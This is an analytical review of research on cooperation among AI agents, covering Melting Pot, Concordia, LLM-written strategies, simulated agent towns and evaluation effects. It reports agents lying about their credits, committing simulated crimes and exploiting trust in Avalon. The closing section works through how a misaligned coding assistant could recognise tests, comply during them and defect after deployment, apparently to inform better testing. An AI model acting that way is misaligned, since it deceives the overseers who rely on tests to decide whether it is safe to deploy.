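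Focal agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios. In a third kind, called universalisation, every player is a copy of one focal agent. If $m$ of the players are focal agents and player $i$ earns $R_i$, the score is their average expected reward:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

The researchers then rescale the scores in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst agent often moves at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" trained directly on that scenario.

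The sum leaves out the background players, so the score measures how well agents do for themselves among strangers, which may have little to do with cooperation. In one prisoner's dilemma scenario, the visitor meets seven unconditional cooperators and does best by defecting.

The table shows average rewards, before rescaling, in this eight-player prisoner's dilemma. The agents collect tokens that represent cooperating or defecting, and when two agents meet, the tokens they hold determine their payoffs. All the agents learned with A3C, a standard algorithm. In training, the selfish agents received their own reward and the prosocial agents received the group's average reward.

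| | Selfish | Prosocial | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With training partners** | 7.1 | 20.0 | – |
| **All copies of one agent** | 7.1 | 19.1 | – |
| **One visitor, seven unconditional cooperators** | 30.9 | 5.7 | 55.7 |
| **Six residents, two unconditional cooperators** | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| **Six residents, two defectors** | 7.4 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| **Four agents, four strangers who seek out cooperators to exploit** | 8.2 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
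| **One visitor, seven who retaliate after two defections** | 52.3 | 8.7 | 60.8 |
| **One visitor, seven who retaliate after one defection** | 32.9 | 9.1 | 36.8 |

Prosocial agents earned almost three times as much as selfish ones with their training partners, but less than selfish ones in five of the six scenarios with unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues attribute similar results in other games to prosocial agents learning only to cooperate during self-play, which lets defectors exploit them.

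Exploitation can't be the whole explanation, because the prosocial visitor earned only 5.7 points even among seven unconditional cooperators, who exploit nobody. In the stag hunt, uncooperative partners don't fully explain the low scores either. Prosocial OPRE agents earned 41.6 points there in self-play. As visitors, they earned 2.4 among strangers who avoid the risky cooperative choice, about the same as a random agent, and only 16.4 among strangers who cooperate, where selfish OPRE agents earned 34.1. Sharing rewards in training may have made the agents "lazy", leaving others to earn the points, which Leibo and colleagues mention as a general problem with prosocial training. The agents may also have depended on other habits of their training partners.

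The background players' rewards are a better sign of cooperativeness than the main score. On average, these players earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. Selfish agents would rank higher on the main score in most of the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, but prosocial agents might rank higher on a score based on their partners' rewards.

Groups sometimes cooperate even though no member would cooperate with copies of itself. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. The best prosocial agents earned 188.6 points each with their training partners, but 28.4 when three of the seven players were strangers who never cleaned. When all seven were copies of one agent, they earned 13.5 each. The cooperation probably came from a division of labour within the original team, where some agents had learned to clean and others to eat.

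Language model agents can also achieve high welfare among familiar partners while being vulnerable to exploitation. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, a version of the board game Diplomacy, players choose between military conquest and the welfare of their own population. Agents built on the leading models of 2023 achieved high total welfare but were exploitable.

### A contest for language-model agents

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applied Melting Pot's approach to language models. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which a "game master" program determines what happens when agents try to act.

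The 2024 contest had 197 participants and agents from 25 teams. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, so that richer teams could not win by using a better one. The teams wrote only the code around the model. This code could give the model a memory, do calculations or rearrange what the model observed.

The agents faced five kinds of situation. Contestants on a reality show discussed and then played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, friends chose a pub, fruit merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 new ones with different places, times, numbers of players and background characters. The agents were again either in the majority or in the minority.

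Each scenario's score ran from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest). The organisers ranked the agents by Elo, a rating based on comparisons between competitors, and the best few then played one another. The average score was 0.426. Agents averaged nearly 0.9 in one scenario but did poorly in most. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent".

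Several participants reported that their agents scored markedly higher on the public scenarios, which suggests that the agents were overfitted to those scenarios. Smith and colleagues also found that some agents lost sight of their task, made selfish decisions or departed from the strategy in their own code. The teams were trying to build agents that could find mutual gains, so the low scores are mainly evidence about the model's capability, not its default behaviour. The scores also come from one small, old model, so they are weak evidence of how newer models would perform.

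Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each situation with the skills it required, which they used to estimate which skills caused the most difficulty. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. But with only five situations, the effect of a skill is hard to separate from the effect of the situation. Every situation except haggling was labelled as requiring persuasion, so the "persuasion" effect could mean only that haggling was easier. Similarly, only the reality show was labelled as requiring agents to follow conventions.

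### Learning to cooperate by inferring the partner's strategy

Melting Pot and the Concordia contest introduce unfamiliar partners during testing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) instead varied the partners during training, and selfish reinforcement learners began to cooperate.

The agents were small neural networks that took as input the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so each player gains 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. In half of the games, an agent played another learning agent. In the other half, it played a scripted partner with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents could infer which kind of partner they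 had only from its moves.

The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other under both of the learning algorithms that the researchers tried. The researchers plot the level of cooperation but don't state it as a percentage. The agents ended up defecting against each other when the researchers told them who their partner was, and also when the researchers removed the scripted partners so that the agents trained only with one another.

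Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, a way of playing that makes cooperation the partner's best response but gives the partner the smaller share of the gains. Suppose an extorter cooperates 80 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a share $y$ of rounds, the extorter cooperates in about $0.8y$ of them, and the average payoffs per round are

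$$\text{extorter: } 2y - 0.8y = 1.2y, \qquad \text{partner: } 2(0.8y) - y = 0.6y.$$

The partner earns most by always cooperating, but even then the extorter earns twice as much as the partner. An agent with these rates would count as a "grudge-holder" in Affonso's classification and would probably be labelled an imperfect tit-for-tat if compared with a list of standard strategies, but neither label would show that it exploits its partner.

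Two extorters with these fixed rules would end in mutual defection, because each cooperates only 80 per cent as often as the other did in the previous round. Learning agents, however, must adapt to their partner during the game to do well against the scripted partners, and this also makes them open to extortion. When two such agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards more cooperation, and training then reinforces the change. Telling agents their partner's identity from the start removes the effect, because they no longer need to adapt during the game.

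The researchers tested these steps separately. An agent trained only with scripted partners learned to find a good response within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two extorters trained together, they moved towards cooperation. With one of the two algorithms, though, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

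In the ablation for the other algorithm, removing the scripted partners also meant replacing the data used to train the network before the games began, so the result may not be due to the change in partners alone. The agents that cooperated with each other had trained together, so the experiment does not test whether they would cooperate with learning agents from another training run. They mostly defected against scripted partners that did not reciprocate, which fits a self-interested strategy of cooperating when the partner's response makes it worthwhile.

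Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could make language models cooperate, since these models also adapt to the text of a conversation and learn from diverse data. That is plausible, but the networks they tested were tiny and played only one game.

### Strategies written by language models

Training partners shape how a reinforcement learner behaves, but users choose a language model's instructions and may copy those that work for others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this process in populations of 512 users.

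The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies in words and then turn them into programs, because calling a language model for every move of every agent would have been expensive. Each prompt specified either a "Collective" attitude, which puts the group first, or a "Selfish" one. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games (a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game), making 9,216 strategies across the three models.

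A program can be tested on histories that would rarely occur in play. In a very thorough version of the strategy method, the researchers ran each program through every possible history of its opponents' cooperation in a four-player, seven-round game, a total of 5,461 situations. In the public goods game, Collective strategies cooperated in 68 per cent of situations for Claude, 67 per cent for GPT and 39 per cent for Gemini. Selfish strategies cooperated in 8, 9 and 14 per cent, respectively.

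These averages mostly describe the last round, because 4,096 of the 5,461 histories lead up to round seven. In every earlier round, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' did, so groups made up entirely of them still did well in the public goods game, while groups of GPT's Selfish strategies earned almost the lowest possible total. The averages of 14 and 9 per cent do not show this difference.

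Gemini's advantage did not hold in every setting. In the common-pool game, its strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 even an all-Collective group achieved only about half of the possible welfare.

### How selection can favour a type that loses to its partners

In the simulation of imitation, each user has a model and an attitude, and the user's agent plays four games per generation. The user then compares results with a random peer. If their payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 are $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, user $i$ copies user $j$'s model and attitude with probability

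$$P(i \text{ copies } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}.$$

The probability is 0.5 when the payoffs are equal and always stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so a single comparison has a weak effect, but small advantages can add up over 2,000 generations. In rare cases, users also switch model or attitude at random.

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
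|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Common pool** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

(Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible, 0 per cent, to the highest, 100 per cent.)

Selfish users took over in large groups, but many Collective users survived in small ones. Willis and colleagues nevertheless expect most Collective users to do worse than Selfish users in mixed groups. Tit-for-tat shows how a type can earn less than its partners and still spread. In Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, it never earns more than its partner, and it earns 9 points to a constant defector's 14. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, while two defectors earn only 10 each. With random pairing, tit-for-tat therefore earns more on average than constant defection once it makes up more than one seventeenth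 of the population.

The same reasoning shows why group size matters. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, each player keeps or contributes 1 point per round, and the researchers double the contributions and divide them among all players. Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds. Some agents contribute in the first round and continue only while everyone else contributes, and the rest always defect. In any mixed group, these cautious cooperators end with 1 point less than the defectors. But in a group of only cautious cooperators, each agent earns 40 points, compared with 20 in a group of only defectors.

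If the other three members of a group of four are all cautious cooperators, an agent earns 18.5 points more by being one too. Otherwise, it earns 0.5 points less than it would by defecting. When cautious cooperators make up a share $x$ of the population, they do better on average if

$$18.5\,x^3 > 0.5\,(1-x^3),$$

which requires $x$ to be above about 30 per cent. In groups of 64, the share must exceed about 95 per cent, mainly because a random group of that size almost always contains a defector. Agents that always contribute would not benefit from this process at any group size above two, because their partners' contributions would not depend on theirs.

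Real Collective strategies are more varied, so these thresholds don't predict the results in the table. Still, Gemini's Collective strategies for this game are closest to "contribute only if all three others did". They were the most common Collective type in groups of four, with 17 per cent of users.

A rise in the number of users labelled Selfish does not always mean more selfish behaviour. In the common-pool game with groups of four, welfare was 91 per cent even though 44 per cent of users were Selfish. Almost all of those users used Gemini, whose strategies sustained the resource in small groups under either label.

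Competition between groups can also affect cooperation without any selection. Tonini and Galke ran tournaments in which two teams of three agents played both within and between teams. Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated more in this set-up than with repeated play or team competition alone, but a third model, Cogito, did not. The prompts could explain part of the increase. Agents in the repeated-play condition were told to maximise their personal score, while those in the combined condition were told to maximise both their team's score and their own.

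### Do similar models cooperate better?

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cooperation depends on the match between two models. It used 23 open-weight models, which form 276 pairs, counting each model paired with itself.

To measure similarity, the researchers gave two models the same texts and recorded their internal activity. The models count as similar if the texts that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores in the main measure ranged from 0.11 to 0.92. The lowest score was for two Gemma models of different sizes, so models from the same family do not always have similar internal activity.

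Each pair played four games. In one, a player gave a one-word hint and the other guessed the secret word. In another, each player claimed part of a dollar, and both got nothing if their claims totalled more than a dollar. The other two were a public goods game and a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. Only the public goods game is a social dilemma, and the other three mainly test whether partners can predict or accommodate each other.

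Some models do better with every partner, which could look like an effect of similarity. Potter and colleagues therefore estimated

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{similarity}_{ij} + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the result when models $i$ and $j$ play, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the general effects of the two models, and $\beta$ is the effect of their similarity. Between the least and the most similar pairs, correct guesses of the secret word rose by 66 per cent. The published estimates imply increases of about 27 per cent in public goods earnings, 24 per cent in the dollar game and 4 per cent in the number game.

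After the researchers accounted for differences in behaviour, the effect remained in the public goods and dollar games but disappeared in the number game. Any tendency of similar models to make similar choices therefore did not explain the results in the first two games. Differences in general knowledge did not explain the main pattern either.

The effect looks much smaller in another analysis, which also accounted for identical models, shared families, shared tokenisers (which split text into pieces) and differences in size. In that analysis, going from the lowest to the highest similarity raised the combined outcome by 0.06. The paper describes the outcome's scale both as standard deviations and as a range from 0 to 1, but the effect is small either way. It was still larger than the effects of the other four factors.

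Similarity may be a proxy for something the researchers could not measure, such as overlapping training data. The results are still a reason to distrust self-play as an estimate of how a model behaves with unfamiliar partners, because a copy is usually among the most similar partners a model can have.

### The agent, the partner and the pairing

If some agents cooperate more with everyone, the difference belongs to the agent. If everyone cooperates more with certain partners, it belongs to the partner. The rest belongs to the pairing, as when two models cooperate with copies of themselves but not with each other. For agent $i$ with partner $j$, the cooperation rate can be written as

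$$c_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + g_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$, $b_j$ and $g_{ij}$ are the effects of agent, partner and pairing, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is chance.

In self-play, the partner changes whenever the agent does, so researchers can't separate these three effects. Han and colleagues attributed 45 per cent of the variation in their payoff-scaling experiment to differences between models, but every model played only itself, so that share combines all three.

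Melting Pot's published scores allow a rough breakdown of the variation in earnings, rather than in cooperation. Across the six prisoner's dilemma scenarios with strangers and six kinds of trained agent (selfish and prosocial versions of three algorithms), the agent accounts for about 32 per cent of the variation, the scenario for 35 per cent and the combination of the two for 33 per cent. The last share is large because the agents' ranking changes with their partners. All three prosocial types earned more than the selfish ones in the scenario where six trained agents met two unconditional cooperators, and less in the other five.

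These shares apply only to that set of agents and scenarios. The scenarios differed in both the partners and the number of agents under test, and a more uniform set of partners would have produced a smaller partner effect. The choice of partners also matters with language models. In the collective-risk game, differences between the scripted partners accounted for most of the variation in what four of the five models paid, but those partners ranged from paying nothing to paying the maximum in every round.

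To estimate the shares for language models, researchers could have every model play the same social dilemma with every other model and with itself, repeating each pairing several times to separate its effect from chance. They should record each model's own cooperation, because its earnings depend heavily on what its partner does. They could then leave out one model at a time and predict how much each of the others cooperates with it from their average cooperation with their remaining partners. If these predictions are accurate, a single cooperativeness score may be enough. If the pairing effect is large, testers will need to try the model with the kinds of partner it will meet in use.

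## Agent societies observed over days and weeks

Most of the experiments so far last a few minutes, and the researchers decide who meets whom. Deployed agents may run for weeks, remember one another and choose their own partners. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied such conditions by placing groups of ten language-model agents in a simulated town for 15 days.

They ran five of these towns, or "worlds", with the same map, rules, roles and starting resources. Four of the worlds each used a single model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5 mini), and the fifth mixed the four.

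Each agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. They keep memories and diaries, talk freely, and can pass laws with 70 per cent approval. Agents are told that assault, theft and arson are crimes, but they have working tools for all three.

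### Survival, crime and deception

Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which built the platform. The company's web page about the same experiment, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives the total number of crimes (successful punches, thefts and arsons) in each world.

| | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | 683 | 5 |
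| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | 4 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |
| **Mixed** | 3 | 237 or 352 | 12 |

The exact counts are unreliable. For the mixed world, the paper lists 237 crimes, while the company's page lists 352. The paper also gives both 28 and 56 as the number of arsons by one agent. But errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between the Claude and Gemini worlds.

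A low crime count can reflect inactivity rather than restraint, as it did for the GPT-5 mini agents. They committed only two crimes, but they never voted on a proposal and failed to do what they needed to survive.

Many crimes are also hard to interpret because the prompts give conflicting instructions about violence. According to the prompts, agents need influence and can gain it by punching or intimidating others, but physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's methods even include "physical confrontations". A model that commits more crimes may therefore be playing its character more dramatically or resolving the contradiction differently. Each prompt also names the model behind the agent, and the agents may have reacted to that name.

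To find deceptions, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check all 70,489 actions for deliberate falsehoods. They then compared the flagged statements with the simulation's records of credits, votes and actions. In all 18 verified cases in the Claude world, an agent told others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when it still had credits to spend. The liar takes help that others may need more, which is a form of free riding that would not show up in a count of crimes.

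The Claude world had the most verified deceptions, but its agents also lived longer than most, so the total doesn't show that they were the most deceptive. Its ten agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, with about one verified deception per eight agent-days. The Grok agents had at most about 40 agent-days and at least about one deception per ten agent-days, so the two rates are similar.

False claims about credits are also unusually easy to check. In the mixed world, the researchers could neither confirm nor refute nine more flags, and if all nine were lies, that world would have 21 deceptions. A lie told to five agents counts as five deceptions. The Claude world's 29 flags came from only about six episodes, and 11 of them concerned declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react. Akkil and colleagues left these 11 out of the total.

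### The same models in mixed company

If a model has a behavioural type, its agents should behave in a recognisable way in both settings. The table shows crimes as a percentage of all actions.

| | Among copies of the same model | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| **Grok** | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Claude** | 0.0 | 0.04 |

The three Grok agents in the mixed world committed 10 crimes in 2,277 actions. At the rate of the all-Grok world, they would have committed about 105. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the surrounding "low-violation majority" restrained them, but elsewhere they say that the Claude agents in the same world lived among a "high-violation majority".

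The Grok agents may have followed the same rule in both worlds. In the all-Grok world, one agent punched another, who immediately punched back, and theft and threats followed within 90 minutes. Suppose each crime provokes $m$ further crimes on average. One unprovoked crime then leads to a total of

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

crimes. If $m$ is 0.9, the total is ten, but if nobody retaliates, it is one. A tenfold drop could therefore come from less retaliatory neighbours, without any change in the agents' norms. One objection is that the mixed world also contained two very violent Gemini agents, who gave others plenty of reason to retaliate. The researchers have released their logs, so others could check whether these agents attacked the Grok agents and how the Grok agents responded.

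The comparison has other problems. The mixed world's three Grok agents had three specific roles, while the all-Grok world's rate is an average over all ten roles. The all-Grok world also lasted only about four days. A fairer comparison would use the same roles and days.

Gemini's three agents differed widely in how many crimes they committed, although their average rate looks stable. Flora committed 114 crimes (7.8 per cent of its actions) and Mira 102 (3.1 per cent), together 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count. Anchor committed three (0.6 per cent), although its role as conflict mediator gave it the most encouragement to fight. Neither the model nor an obvious reading of the role would have predicted which agents became violent. Only repeated runs could show whether Flora and Mira would become violent again or whether early events in this run led to their violence.

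The Claude agents are a useful test of the idea that agents adopt the norms of those around them, which Akkil and colleagues call "normative drift". Only one of the two Claude agents in the mixed world, Kade, committed any offences, although Emergence AI describes Claude agents as adopting coercive tactics there. Kade's three offences were one threat against Flora and two thefts from it, after Flora had repeatedly burned down Kade's home and the library.

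In the Claude world, no agent ever burned down Kade's home, so we don't know how Kade would have reacted there. An agent that retaliates only after severe provocation would look peaceful among peaceful neighbours, just as tit-for-tat and grim trigger play identically against a partner that always cooperates. Kade's behaviour is therefore consistent with a stable type that the Claude world never tested.

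None of the verified deceptions in the mixed world came from its two Claude agents. This is weak evidence of a change, because the ten agents in the Claude world produced six episodes, and at that rate two agents would be expected to produce only about one.

### Could the first week predict the rest?

Akkil and colleagues claim that the worlds' different outcomes were visible within the first week, and that predicting them from early data therefore looks feasible. They did not test this by making and scoring a forecast. In two of the five worlds, early data could not have predicted a later outcome, because all the Grok and GPT-5 mini agents had died by the end of that week.

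The daily totals from the automated classifier allow a rough check for the other three. (These totals cover 17 calendar dates and include attempts and mere mentions of crimes, so they are higher than the crime counts.)

| | Flags after 7 dates | Forecast at the same daily rate | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 249 | 605 | 1,018 |
| **Mixed** | 127 | 308 | 600 |
| **Claude** | 0 | 0 | 29 |

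Forecasts based on the first week put the three worlds in the correct order, but they are 40 to 50 per cent too low for the Gemini and mixed worlds. In the Claude world, the first flags appeared on the tenth date, so the first week gave no warning of the deceptions that later set that world apart.

The crime count in the mixed world also changed course after the first week, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to saturation or to restraint that emerged among the agents. There is a simpler explanation on the company's page, which is that seven of the ten agents died on 8 April, the eleventh date, and the count levelled off after that.

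The outcome labels are another weak point. Akkil and colleagues assigned the labels and define "collapse" as fewer than half of the agents still operating before the end. The GPT-5 mini and mixed worlds also meet this definition, but the paper labels them "dysfunction" and "complexity". A forecast needs outcomes that an outsider could determine from a fixed rule.

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report that its general character was the same each time. This makes the largest contrasts, such as the one between the Claude and Gemini worlds, more credible. But the published figures describe one representative run per world, so readers can't tell how much crime rates, survival or deceptions varied between runs. Akkil and colleagues say that the results illustrate what the platform can show and do not support causal claims about the models.

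### The same society run ten times

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a society of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions. All the agents used the same Qwen model, but each had its own persona and a memory that it wrote itself. They had no task and could post publicly, send private messages or talk in groups.

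Agents contacted many others at first and then concentrated on a few. The researchers counted a pair as a lasting tie if the two were in contact in at least seven consecutive hours, including by reading each other's posts. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs formed such a tie in each run. These ties show whether relationships between particular agents are repeatable, but they don't measure cooperation, because the agents had nothing to gain or lose.

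Of the 544 pairs that formed a lasting tie in any of the ten runs, 370 did so in only one run and 23 did so in at least four. If every pair had been equally likely to form a tie, the expected number with ties in at least four runs would have been 3.5. But sociable agents form more ties with everyone, so the researchers also shuffled partners while keeping each agent's number of ties the same, which raised the expected number to 12.2. The remaining excess suggests that some pairs suited each other, much like the pairing effect in controlled tests with different partners.

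Alisch and colleagues then asked whether the first two hours of contact predicted a lasting tie. They passed the agents' messages through other language models and used the models' internal activity to score how strongly each message expressed 11 emotions and 241 traits. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two agents' differences from the group's average scores, their alignment is

$$\frac{d_A \cdot d_B}{\lVert d_A\rVert\,\lVert d_B\rVert},$$

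which is 1 when both differ from the average in the same direction and −1 when they differ in opposite directions. Similar personalities did little to predict which pairs would last. But when two agents' expression was both aligned and unusually strong, their hourly chance of forming a lasting tie was 5.2 to 5.4 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for all pairs in contact.

Unlike Akkil and colleagues, they scored their forecasts on held-out data, fitting the method to nine runs and testing it on the tenth. The score (AUC) is the probability that a pair that formed a lasting tie ranks above a pair that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

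| Information used for the forecast | AUC |
|---|---|
| **Hour of first contact** | 0.54 |
| **Similarity of personas** | 0.55 |
| **Expression at first contact** | 0.65 |
| **How much the pair talked in those two hours, and earlier activity** | 0.75 |
| **All of these** | 0.76 |

How agents express themselves when they first meet has some predictive value, but it adds almost nothing once we know how much the pair talked. A simple count of messages predicts better than elaborate measurements of emotion and personality. Agents who talk a lot tend to keep talking, just as a player's last move helps predict the next one.

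The prediction also failed with another model. In one world run with Llama 4 Scout, pairs whose emotional expression was aligned and strong formed lasting ties at 1.39 times the normal rate, a larger effect than in the original worlds. The researchers then ran nine more Llama worlds, and the average over all ten was 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The first run alone would have suggested that the finding carried over to a new model. The published details of Emergence World, such as which Gemini agents became violent, also come from single runs.

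The excess of recurring pairs did not appear in the Llama worlds either. Only 11 pairs formed a tie in three or more of the ten runs, compared with about 21 expected from the shuffled networks. The first-contact effect appeared at least partly with two other sets of personas, but not with a third. These results are therefore repeatable for one combination of model and personas, but do not hold for agent societies in general.

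### Reputations and memories

Agents that remember one another can also form reputations. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five agents play 50 games of Avalon in a row. In each game, three good players try to complete missions, and two evil players secretly try to sabotage them. Players propose and vote on the team for each mission, so trusted players get more chances to take part. After every game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another, which they received in later games.

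Ellawela counted the positive words in the notes from the first 20 games to find the two players with the best reputations and the two with the worst. In the remaining 30 games, the players with the best reputations joined approved teams 150 times, 46 per cent more than those with the worst, who joined 103 times.

All five agents ran on GPT-5.1 with the same instructions, apart from their names and the roles dealt to them in each game, so their reputations can't reflect different models or personas. Luck in which roles they were dealt is a likely cause. In their notes, the agents called one player, Bob, "straightforward" 27 times after he played a good role and never after an evil one. They wrote these notes after the roles were revealed, so a player dealt more good roles in the first 20 games would probably have received more praise.

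The reputations may also have formed very early. In the third game, Bob already preferred a team of Alice and Diana because they tended to play "straightforwardly", and these two later had the best reputations. Such a preference could easily sustain itself, but Ellawela would need to repeat the series with the names shuffled to find out whether it did. The 46 per cent comes from a single series and compares two players with two others.

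Reputation was also of doubtful use, because roles were assigned at random in each game. A player who had been honest in ten games was as likely as anyone else to be evil in the next. The agents sometimes noticed this. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games could be "a trap". In a separate comparison across different group sizes, the good side won 20 of 60 games with memory and 12 of 60 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

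Evil players could also exploit early trust. They let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 games with low effort. The prompt told evil players to appear trustworthy, so this shows capability rather than a spontaneous tendency to deceive. Even so, early cooperation in a short trial is weak evidence of cooperativeness when a capable agent has a reason to fake it.

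The Avalon agents came to differ only through their memories. Alisch and colleagues tested the effect of memory by exchanging memories between agents. They used one agent with an authoritarian persona and 20 ordinary ones. When an ordinary agent received the authoritarian agent's memory but kept its own persona, its answers on a set of personality tests moved more than halfway towards the authoritarian agent's. Exchanging the personas instead had a slightly smaller effect.

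A swap in a running society also affected the other agents. Two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, exchanged memories and conversation histories but kept their personas. In a comparison run without the swap, Leonard's regular partner, Mary, sent him 574 messages. After the swap, she sent him none and began writing to Jacquelynn, who now had Leonard's memories.

These tests measured personality and communication, not cooperation, and all 20 test pairs shared the same authoritarian agent. Still, a tester who wants to know how a long-running agent will behave should test it with its accumulated memory and retest it as that memory grows.

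### Bargains and coordination in the wild

Emergence World gives some indication of how agents trade when nobody tells them to. In the mixed world, each agent gave others an average of 4.4 credits a day, compared with 0.8 in the Claude world. The world with the most trade was not the one where agents survived best. Agents in the Grok world alone also made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals and no completed bribes across all five worlds. Counting offers would therefore greatly overstate how often agents reach and keep agreements.

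Outside such simulations, agents with many different owners already interact on social networks such as Moltbook and Chirper.ai. Alisch and colleagues cite studies of both sites that found that the agents' networks were more concentrated than human ones, with an unusually dominant core. Such network data show who interacts with whom. To learn whether agents bargain honestly for their owners, researchers would also need records of what the agents offered, what they agreed to and whether they delivered it.

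Agents can also cooperate in ways their operators do not want. If hundreds of agents joined an unauthorised effort, a measure based only on how well they worked together would rate it a success.

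## Whether being evaluated changes what agents do

Researchers measure cooperation in experiments to learn how agents will behave outside them. Being evaluated could change agents' behaviour in at least four ways, and detecting each one requires a different comparison.

| | Example in a social dilemma | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent recognises a test** | A model identifies a prisoner's dilemma and gives the textbook answer | The same payoffs in a setting that does not look like a test |
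| **The agent believes someone is watching** | A model contributes more because the prompt mentions an auditor | The same game with and without the auditor |
| **The procedure alters play** | A question about the partner's next move makes the agent consider retaliation | The same game with and without the question |
| **Developers train on the game** | A model has learned to cooperate in a published benchmark | The published game and an unpublished equivalent |

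These effects can occur separately. An employer may read an agent's messages during ordinary office work, so the agent is observed without being tested. A model trained on a benchmark may cooperate in it because of that training, without recognising that it is being tested.

### Testing as a strategic interaction

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that testing is a game between the tester and the AI, because a capable system may adjust its behaviour to pass. The system does not need consciousness or real desires to do this. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode.

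In the main example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and plans to use it 10,000 times afterwards. Each time, the assistant can comply by writing secure code or defect by writing code with a security hole. The company deploys it only if no test reveals a defection. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it prefers to defect once deployed.

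If a misaligned assistant defected at random in 1 per cent of cases, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. A clean record would then lower the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can distinguish tests from real use can comply in every test and defect in every deployment, in which case a clean record would leave the odds even.

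An assistant that cannot distinguish them has to defect with the same probability $p$ in both. Suppose each defection after deployment is worth 1 to it and everything else is worth 0. It then does best by maximising

$$(1-p)^{1000}\times 10{,}000\,p,$$

which gives $p = 1/1001$. It passes the tests with a probability of 37 per cent and, if it passes, defects about 10 times in 10,000 uses. Realistic tests therefore catch most such assistants and also restrain the ones that pass. If complying in deployment were worth even 1 per cent as much to the assistant as defecting, the same calculation would give $p = 0$, because it would have too much to lose by failing a test.

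The result changes if real use occasionally contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, such as a confirmed bank transfer. If the sign appears in one deployment in a hundred and never in a test, the assistant does best by complying until it sees the sign. It then passes every test, however many are run, and defects about 100 times. If instead only tests contain telltale signs, their absence suggests real use, so the assistant may defect in a test that lacks them and get caught.

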